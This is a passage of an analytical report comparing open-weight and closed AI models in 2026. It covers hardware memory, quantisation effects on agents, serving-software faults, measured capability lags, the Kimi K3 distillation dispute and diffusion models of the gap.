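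Unsloth's smallest version of Kimi K3 is 594 GB and runs on a Mac Studio connected to a second machine with 128 GB of memory. Unsloth describes it as a 1-bit model, but its size works out to an average of 1.7 bits per weight. Its most probable next token matches the original model's 79% of the time, compared with 90% for an 861 GB version. These percentages don't measure success on tasks. A different token often expresses the same thing, but an agent produces thousands of tokens in a row, and some of the differences will matter. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* recommends a 3-bit version of that model for machines with 128 GB of memory.

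A model's context can take up more memory than its weights. To avoid recomputing earlier results for every new token, the software keeps a cache of numbers for each token in the context. The cache holds two lists, called keys and values, for each key-value head in each layer. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each list has 128 numbers. Its cache therefore holds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, which take 262,144 bytes at 2 bytes per number. A context of 100,000 tokens needs 26 GB and the weights at 4 bits need 16 GB, so the two together do not fit on an RTX 5090.

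Agents fill long contexts quickly because every tool result stays in the record. *QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a single session that passed 234,000 tokens in OpenClaw, a popular harness. Newer designs need less memory for each token. According to Modular's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, that model's cache is 4.4 times smaller than the full GLM-5.3's. Without such a design, the owner has to shorten the context, and the harness then has to drop or summarise earlier steps.

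The context limit can be lower than the owner thinks. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) set llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, to a context of 16,384 tokens and four simultaneous requests. The program split the context equally, so each request got 4,096 tokens, fewer than many source files contain.

### Why speed depends on memory bandwidth

To generate one token, the processor has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. For a single user this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed has a ceiling:

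tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8).

An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second from its memory. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token reads 13.5 GB per token at 4 bits, so it cannot exceed 133 tokens per second. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, which activates only a few parts of the network for each token. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active. It reads only 1.7 GB per token at 4 bits, but all its parameters must stay in memory because the active parts change from token to token.

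Real speeds fall well short of the ceiling, especially for mixtures of experts. Artificial Analysis measured 148 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on hosted services and 60 for Gemma 4 31B. The Qwen model was only about 2.5 times as fast, although it has about a tenth as many active parameters. Bottlenecks in the inference programs also hold back speed, even on cards with ample memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

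At published speeds, an agentic task that generates one million tokens takes this long:

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Time for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini on two RTX 3090 gaming cards | 200 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Kimi K3 on Nvidia B200 data-centre accelerators, one request at a time | 20 | 13 hours 53 minutes |
| Inkling 2 Mini at 4 bits on another local machine | 12.3 | 22 hours 35 minutes |

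The first speed comes from Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), the second from Unsloth, and the third from SvelteBench, a public test of web programming. The same model ran sixteen times as fast in one setup as in another, so a local speed figure means little unless one knows the machine and software.

A million generated tokens is a long job; *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 per task on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. Generating 75,000 tokens would take about six minutes at 200 tokens per second and about an hour at 20, not counting the time to run tools and read their output. A processor reads input much faster than it writes because it can handle many tokens in parallel, but if the harness changes an early part of the record, the model has to reprocess everything after it. On a machine that reads 1,000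 tokens per second, a change near the start of a 234,000-token session would cause a pause of about four minutes.

Hosting companies have an advantage because one pass through the weights can serve several customers. Unsloth lists Kimi K3 on B200s at 20 tokens per second for one request but more than 120 in total across simultaneous requests. A person running one agent at home pays for the whole machine but uses a fraction of its capacity.

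### The lag of models that fit on one graphics card

Epoch AI's August 2025 study found that the best models that can run on a single top gaming GPU matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in July 2025. The first closed model in the data to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, with 75% in December 2024, so the lag on this test is seven months.

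Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch compared models on GPQA Diamond, a second multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro, people's votes on chat replies, and the Artificial Analysis index of the time. A model can do well on all of these without being able to finish a long job with tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence about agents.

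Epoch does not seem to have repeated the study for agentic work, but Artificial Analysis (2026) has since compared small models with larger ones. In April 2026, it gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 55 on its Agentic Index, while GPT-5, then eight months old, scored 46 at medium effort. On this measure, small models had overtaken a recent flagship, though not at its strongest setting. Qwen3.5 27B was far behind on factual knowledge, scoring −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test that penalises wrong answers. Smaller models have less room to store facts, but an agent can make up for some of that by searching the web.

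The other result concerns its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Willison (2026) reported in August that it scored 52 on the general Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. In June, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from early March. Qwen3.8-27B is slightly weaker than GLM-5.2, so it would match GPT-5.4 at best, which puts it at least five months behind the frontier. This estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis revises its index. Also in August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63.

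At 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B needs 54 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. Someone with one card would run a compressed copy, and an index score for the full model does not measure how well that copy works.

### Developers' claims and independent tests

Developers of small models report agentic scores close to those of much larger ones. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 73.4% on the code-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 52.0% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to the news site TokenFeed. In CAISI's own runs of the benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The harnesses differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if a 35-billion-parameter model really is within two points of GLM-5.2 on this test, either small models have become very good at short repairs or their developers have trained them heavily for the benchmark. Testing the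 models on longer tasks would help show which explanation is right.

Inkling 2 Mini, a model for a gaming PC, scores 48.2% on version 1.1 of the DeepSWE benchmark, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*. Unsloth's benchmark table for Kimi K3 lists GLM-5.2 at 46.2%, Kimi K3 at 67.5%, Claude Fable 5 at 70.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. If the versions of the test are comparable, Inkling 2 Mini roughly matches GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, and is more than 20 points below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the closed models of the summer.

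Inkling 2 Mini has looked weaker in independent use. Botmonster Tech reports that the first outside test on real coding work ranked it below Qwen3.8-27B because it read the code but edited no files. This is one early test, and a fault in the harness or the prompt format could produce the same behaviour. The model may also be fine for research tasks, which mostly involve reading.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen and Gemma models on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by talking to a simulated user and calling tools. On telephone support, Qwen3.6-27B completed 96% of the tasks and Gemma 4 31B completed 67%. On retail orders the two were much closer, at 53% and 48%. The results agree with Alibaba's claim that Qwen is the stronger agent, but they also show that a score on one kind of job reveals little about performance on another.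 The experiment included no closed model, so it doesn't measure how far these models lag behind closed ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran six open-weight models through 104 tasks in OpenClaw, six times each, and scored them from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.43, the 35-billion-parameter version 0.67 and the 397-billion-parameter version 0.70. The step from 9 to 35 billion parameters gained nearly seven times as much as the step from 35 to 397 billion. For everyday assistant tasks, then, it may matter most whether a machine can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters. Harder work could be different, since Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks suggests that improvements to the largest models still raise performance on long tasks.

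Laptops are below that threshold for many users. Lasn tested three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. Nearly all single tool calls succeeded, even on the smallest model. In the agent loop, where one call depends on the result of another, the smallest model passed three of six checks, or five when he let it reason before answering. He could not run the two larger models on this test because other programs were using the memory. Reasoning made the largest model worse at programming, reducing its correct functions from ten to five and increasing the time taken from 51 seconds to 14 minutes.

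Some tests are too easy to show a gap. On SvelteBench, Gemma 4 31B scores 100% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.9%, but this difference is not good evidence that Gemma is the better model.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card (quoted in Willison, 2025). By late 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8-27B held the top places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and no model from the gpt-oss, Gemma, Mistral or Nvidia Nemotron families was among the leaders. The ranking uses a composite index, so a lower-ranked model could still be the best choice for a particular agent.

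Ellis (2026) gives a longer account from daily use in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. He runs a small software company and bought an RTX 6000 Pro workstation card, which he says paid for itself within two or three months. He still does not trust local Qwen models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and invent facts. He finds these problems worst when he compresses the model enough to fit on a consumer card.

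### What quantisation does to an agent

Jang and colleagues' experiment shows how Ellis's impression can be consistent with the usual finding that 4-bit models are nearly as good as the originals. They ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 456 simulated conversations per setting, and found no significant change in the final score in any of ten combinations of model and task type. Gemma 4 31B's score on telephone support, for example, went from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

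The score barely moved because τ²-bench ends a conversation only after ten failed calls. Gemma usually recovered from the extra errors and finished the task, only more slowly. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. A real system may tolerate fewer errors, for example if a wrong call sends a payment.

Quantisation made Gemma's existing mistakes more frequent but introduced almost no new kinds. Qwen3.6-27B rarely named a tool that wasn't available, and the rate was about the same at 4 bits as at 16. The researchers suggest that the small errors from rounding the weights change only close decisions, where the model was already sometimes wrong. An owner could therefore judge whether compression is risky by checking the model's errors at full precision. In their tests, prompting the agent to diagnose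 and retry each failed call removed the damage from quantisation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. It tested Mistral's coding model Devstral Small and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. At 4 bits the files shrank by a factor of 3.4, and no model lost a significant amount of accuracy. But the smallest Qwen model, which had often solved problems at the first attempt, now needed repeated rounds of running and correcting its code. On a slow home machine, the extra rounds mean a longer wait for the same result.

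In Zhang and colleagues' tests, compressing models to 4 bits hurt performance most on coding, command-line work and compliance checks, while performance on research and retrieval held steady or improved. They also conclude that large models tolerate compression better, but size predicts the loss only roughly. The two largest gains came from models above 200 billion parameters, although the worst loss, 5%, was in a 30-billion-parameter model rather than the smallest one.

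Ordinary compression below 3 bits can make an agent fail nearly every task. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on chains of up to six calls to simple weather tools, with most requests in Polish. Between 3 and 2 bits, the best model's success rate fell from 72% to 4%, and the other two models' rates also collapsed. At 2 bits, the best model mostly made up an answer without finishing the work. An earlier run had placed the collapse between 4 and 3 bits because a flaw in the answer key caused correct but rounded answers to be marked wrong.

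The compression method may shift this limit. In November 2026, PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2.5, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes up 5.9 GB, or about 1.7 bits per weight. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026), PrismML reports agentic scores close to the original's and shows the model making 180 tool calls offline to fix a bug. The method also makes a large difference in Unsloth's comparison of Kimi K3 versions by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The original has a perplexity of 1.5, Unsloth's 594 GB version 2.6, and another group's 619 GB version 55. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither result replaces an independent test on long tasks.

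Studies of 8-bit models disagree. Jang and colleagues found almost no loss at 8 bits. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that an 8-bit research agent ran each step 45% faster but retried 3.5 times as often, so it took longer overall. The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies tested two kinds of 8-bit model. Jang and colleagues rounded only the weights, while the second experiment also rounded the intermediate results of the calculation.

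Small experiments can also give conflicting results. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two older models on twenty tasks in which tools temporarily failed. Depending on the prompt, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B did anywhere from 50 points better to 35 points worse than the 8-bit version. Someone who chooses between two versions of a model by trying them on a few tasks may therefore be choosing by chance.

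### Compressing or shortening the context

Owners can also quantise the cache of keys and values, which lets a longer context fit. The loss again depends on the method. In *SAW-INT4* (2026), simple rounding to 4 bits took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from an average of 76% on five benchmarks to zero, while more careful methods lost one to four points. In a test closer to agentic work, *UltraQuant* (2026) had two large models repair code in 100 repository tasks with a 4-bit cache, keeping the first and last two layers at 16 bits. The number of solved tasks stayed within a few points of the original. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a median of 99.4% of the original accuracy with a 4-bit cache and 99.5% with an 8-bit one, across 35 benchmarks, with the weights at 4 bits in both cases.

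*SplitZip* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which an 8-bit cache lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on questions about long documents from 51.6% to 46.9%. Those percentages match 33 and 30 correct answers out of 64, so the drop may amount to three questions. The paper also proposes a lossless way to compress the cache, which gives its authors a reason to look for damage from the 8-bit version.

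Controlled studies of a shortened context are harder to find. Such a study would give the same agent the same long tasks with different context windows, say 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Until someone does this, an owner who halves the context to fit the model on a GPU cannot know how much performance the agent loses.

### The same weights on different software

Serving software alone can eliminate most of a model's valid tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the tool use of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's own service answered 4,000 test requests with 1,286 valid tool calls and no formatting errors, while the same weights on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

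There were three faults. First, vLLM dropped a setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then wrote plain text instead of calling a tool. Second, vLLM converted empty messages into a form that appeared in the prompt as stray code. Third, its parser discarded calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format, which the model sometimes copied from earlier messages. After fixes on both sides, 1,007 of 1,325 attempted calls (76%) were valid.

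Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that it can name only listed tools. Part of Kimi's reliability on Moonshot's service therefore comes from the company's servers, and people who download the weights do not get it.

Moonshot found that hosting companies had similar trouble. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) introduces a public check for this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the check sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's service, to see whether the model calls a tool when it should and formats the call correctly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the release of Kimi K2.6, describes the differences between hosts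 as widespread and traces many complaints to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token.

Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it gains when customers distrust other hosts. But the tests on vLLM showed the same kind of problem, and anyone can repeat the tool-call check. Moonshot's full set of checks now also includes a long mathematics test, because cache faults and quantisation losses often show up only in long outputs. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is far more hardware than most self-hosters have.

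### What people have measured on each kind of machine

Where a cell in the table is blank, no agentic result or lag estimate seems to exist for that combination. The scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Hardware | Models that fit | Measured agentic performance | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 16 to 36 GB | Gemma 4 E4B; Gemma 4 26B A4B at 4 bits | E4B with reasoning: 14 of 14 tool calls, 5 of 6 agent-loop checks (Lasn) | |
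| One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits | Telephone support at 4 bits: Qwen3.6-27B 96.9%, Gemma 4 31B 65.4% (Jang and colleagues) | 6 to 12 months in August 2025, mainly on questions and chat (Epoch AI); at least 5 months in August 2026 for the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B, on a composite index |
| 128 to 192 GB, in one machine or two workstation cards | GLM-5.3-Flash at 3 or 4 bits | | |
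| 610 to 880 GB | Kimi K3 at 1 or 2 bits; GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | | |
| Server with eight data-centre accelerators | Kimi K3 as released; GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps of a simulated network attack; GLM-5.2: 41.7% on PortBench | About 6 months for both, on hacking tasks for Kimi K3 and overall for GLM-5.2 |

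## Why does the gap exist, and will it last?

### How small differences grow over a long task

Open-weight models come close to closed ones on short questions but fall behind on long tasks, partly because small differences in accuracy per step compound. If a task has *n* steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right independently with probability *p*, then it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

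| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

A difference of one percentage point in success rate per step would hardly show on a short test, but over 100 steps the better agent would succeed nearly three times as often as the other.

The formula treats every error as fatal, but real agents read error messages and try again. If the weaker agent repairs three quarters of its mistakes, only 0.5% of its steps are fatal, and it finishes 61% of the 100-step tasks, more than the 99% agent finishes without repairing any. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. Recovery may therefore matter as much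 as accuracy per step, which fits Irregular's view that Kimi K3 struggles to recover from setbacks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's time-horizon data. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, a constant failure rate gives a success rate of 2^(−t/h) on tasks of length *t*, so doubling the length squares the success rate. This model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, and Ord took it as a sign that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts, from about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours to more than 20% on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6%, but his formula gives 0.4%, so the difference between humans and the model is larger than he says.

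Gus Hamilton replied with a more flexible curve, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/h)^k). A value of *k* below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* to be about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant rate was probably wrong. If *k* is 0.6 and one agent completes certain tasks half the time, an agent with half its time horizon would complete 35% of them, compared with 25% under a constant rate.

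The concession may have been premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's curve could also arise if the failure rate is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. Among long tasks, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so its successes come from easy ones and the overall curve flattens.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Under Zhao's assumptions, if the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's first data release, five frontier models succeeded in both runs more often than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the pattern could appear if human time is a poor measure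 of difficulty. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

Compounding errors also don't explain every failure on a long task. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated network attack, and the cause looks more like a single step it couldn't do than a build-up of small errors.

### Compute, practice and harnesses

The most obvious reason closed models make fewer mistakes is that their developers can afford far more computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run, so a richer company can also test more ideas.

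Ranking depends on more than money, however. In July 2026, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, ahead of the best models from Meta and Google. He suggests that Chinese laboratories can use a larger share of their processors for training because they have fewer customers to serve. Moonshot AI's attention to efficiency also helped. The company says that changes to K3's architecture and training recipe made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

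Another cause of the gap is how much practice models get on agentic tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Training agents this way requires a large stock of simulated workplaces with tools, tasks and reliable scoring. Interconnects puts Anthropic's data budgets in the billions of dollars and describes China's data industry as emerging and far behind.

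This evidence is indirect, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of two models that differ only in how much of this practice they had. In another Interconnects post, Lambert expected open models to stay closest to frontier models in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. Later results fit that prediction, with GLM-5.3 placing second on FrontierSWE and a much wider gap in exploit development. But Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can raise public benchmark scores by building practice environments that closely resemble the tests, so the coding gap may be wider in real work than on benchmarks.

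A developer that builds both the model and the harness can also fit them to each other. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of agentic benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute part of that preference to Anthropic's products, including Claude Code, and much of the rest to the limits of benchmarks. One firm's preference is weak evidence, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, which would require testing several models, each in several harnesses. The harness should be the easiest advantage to copy, because an open-weight model can run in a closed developer's harness, as GLM-5.3 did on FrontierSWE.

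Closed laboratories also have models that nobody outside can use. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and if Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. With a 114-day delay, an open-weight model four months behind the best public model could be nearly eight months behind the best model in existence. Companies can use their unreleased models in their own research, and rivals cannot collect those models' outputs.

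### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers or records of tool use, and trains the student to reproduce them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The practice is legal in itself and also common outside China, but Anthropic and OpenAI object to rivals distilling their models without permission.

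On 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3 launched, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable. As quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

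Some public evidence supports this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели* (2026), a Russian report. According to the same report, Anthropic in February attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges through fake accounts to Moonshot. A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on text written by Claude. But such text also appears across the web, and K3's answers don't show which Claude model it came from or how much it contributed.

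The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another argument. K3 does well on general benchmarks but much worse on developing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would lack that skill. This is plausible, but K3 would show the same pattern if it had just been trained less on hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 on the same test.

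Moonshot's employees and others rejected the charge. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian of Moonshot joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July. Other critics objected that Kratsios gave no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval between the releases and said that many US companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). At least one US company has trained a model on a Chinese model's output. Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes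 Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Xian's timing argument is weaker than it sounds. The 114 days that Cloutier and colleagues count from mid-February end around 9 June, and Xian's date may mark Fable's return after Anthropic took its top models offline that month. Five weeks is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but developers usually distil late in training, when they refine an existing model, and this needs far less time and data. The timing argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models.

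It is unclear how much distillation narrows the gap, whether or not Moonshot used it. Epoch AI's Ho estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, but he calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's experiment in distilling its R1 model into smaller Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter version kept 95% of R1's score on a mathematics test but only 69% of its score on GPQA Diamond, so the benefit depends heavily on the test.

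Distillation requires very little data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. He also relays Lambert's point that copied answers cannot replace the large-scale trial and error a model generally needs to do itself to reason well across many environments. Lambert thinks distillation contributed at most a small part of K3's ability.

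Events in the autumn partly tested how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, after US companies tightened their defences against it. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, then quoted an unnamed source who blamed these safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. If the source is right, distillation had been helping Z.ai develop its models. But Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which suggests that losing some access to US models slows these companies but doesn't stop them.

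### The diffusion argument, tested against the lags

Each year a given capability gets cheaper to train, which helps both leaders and followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a simple model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer's investment *i* buys computation *f*ₕ(*i*), and the developer's algorithms turn that computation into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time.

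The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the biggest spender still discovers new capabilities first, while other developers reach its earlier level.

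Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers get the same efficiency gains and that they can use only models they train themselves. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, and both widen the lead. A performance ceiling narrows it, because the leader cannot improve further on a task once it is solved. If a leader publishes its weights, others avoid the cost of training.

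The model also gives a rough prediction of the lag. Pilz and colleagues cite studies in which better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months and better hardware doubled the computation per dollar every two years. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given performance about every 6.5 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need 3.3 halvings, or nearly 22 months, to match the leader's present performance. The lags of four to eight months that evaluators measured in 2026 correspond to a leader's budget only 1.5 to 2.3 times the follower's.

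Something other than cheaper training must have closed the rest of the gap. The likely candidates are published research, staff who change employers, and distillation. If distillation alone cut compute needs fourfold, the predicted lag would fall to about nine months. This estimate is crude because the rates come from image recognition and hardware before 2023. However, Moonshot's reported gain of 2.5 times between July 2025 and July 2026 is almost exactly what halving every nine months would give.

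The history since 2023 is harder to interpret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each era.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Source |
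|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | More than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | None yet | 11 months and counting | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

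The two sources disagree about whether DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models by mid-2025, which shows how much the answer depends on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but this is based on three eras and depends on which model the time is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, and measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, well short of a halving.

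Other series show less movement. Epoch AI's average lag was three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Both central predictions of Pilz and colleagues hold up, since capabilities spread within months and closed developers kept reaching new ones first. The lags don't clearly show the leaders getting further ahead in time, but their lead in ability may still be growing, because a four-month lag means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

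### What could widen or narrow the gap

Limited access to chips is the most immediate threat to the followers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot depends on such centres. According to a source quoted in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses them entirely, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

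A developer's lag behind the frontier grows between releases, so releasing every 12 months instead of every six adds three months to its average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last one was. Other developers' releases would keep the overall gap from growing by that much. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than their rivals do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems.

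Developers can also widen the gap by withholding the weights of their best models. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but by April 2026 was reportedly preparing a closed one, although it said it would eventually release open versions of its next generation of models. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases in the spring, but in July it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. That month, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Interconnects points out that Chinese laboratories originally released weights to win users and attention, and that incentive could weaken once the laboratories have enough paying customers.

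Progress on closed models may also accelerate. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. Ho expects AI to increasingly speed up AI research, which would favour whoever can run the most copies of the best model. That could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

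Cheaper training helps narrow the gap, as long as the new methods are public. Gated Delta Networks, a design for processing long texts with less memory, was published in academic work in late 2024, and Kimi K3 used a related design by mid-2026. Closed developers can read the same papers, so these advances help open-weight developers catch up most when closed developers already use something similar in secret. Better public harnesses could also offset some of the advantage that closed developers get from fitting a harness to their own model.

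New entrants make the measured gap more likely to shrink, because only one of them has to publish a model close to the frontier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists five Chinese companies, including Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi, whose open-weight models led OpenRouter by weekly tokens in July. The entrants also include two American developers, Amazon with its Ergo models and Thinking Machines with its Inkling models, which are not subject to the chip controls.

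### Forecasts

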